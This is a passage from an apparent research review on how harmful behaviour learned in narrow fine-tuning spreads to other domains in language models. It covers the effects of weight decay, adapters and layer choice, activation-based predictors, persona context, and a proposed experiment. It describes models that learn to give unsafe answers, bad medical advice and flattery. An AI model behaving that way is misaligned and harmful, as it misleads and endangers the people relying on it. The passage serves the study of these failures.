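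The attempts to change the slope are more informative about the prior. Stronger weight decay corresponds roughly to a narrower Gaussian prior. In a 14-billion-parameter model, neither varying weight decay nor replacing full fine-tuning with adapters of various ranks changed the slope for unsafe answers by more than 0.13. These settings affected how much harmful behaviour the model learned but had little effect on how far it spread. Restricting training to the last three layers lowered the slope in all ten pairs of domains, by a median of 0.28. When the model was trained on medical data and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the pooled slope was 0.63 if only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 if only the last three were.

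Choosing which layers can change also changes which functions lie close to the starting model, so we would expect a difference in slope if the prior over functions determines how behaviour spreads. But the choice of layers did not affect how flattery spread, and Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure the prior mass of the narrow or general solutions in either case. They regard the cause of the depth effect as an open question.

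Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded a model's internal activations on each test question before fine-tuning and used them to predict how harmful its answers to that question would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation on questions left out of the fit. They note that the earlier model alone did not determine the outcome, because different harmful data sets did not lead to nearly identical scores. Fitting the predictor also required scores from models that had already been fine-tuned.

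*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern for context. Models were fine-tuned under different system messages, the instructions that precede a conversation, and then tested under other messages. The new behaviour stayed more confined to its training context when the training message evoked a character further from the model's default. Distance between characters could help define a prior, but it is not itself a probability.

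Researchers could run the missing experiment on a small scale by repeating Peleg and Hein's search for random networks that fit a few images, using images in which colour and shape always agree. They could then record what share of those networks sort by colour when the two disagree, and compare it with the share among trained networks. A match would be evidence that prior mass determines which rule a network learns when the training data fit both. For a language model, the search would have to sample random changes to a pretrained model's weights, and practically none of those changes would produce a model that gives fluent bad medical advice and does nothing worse.
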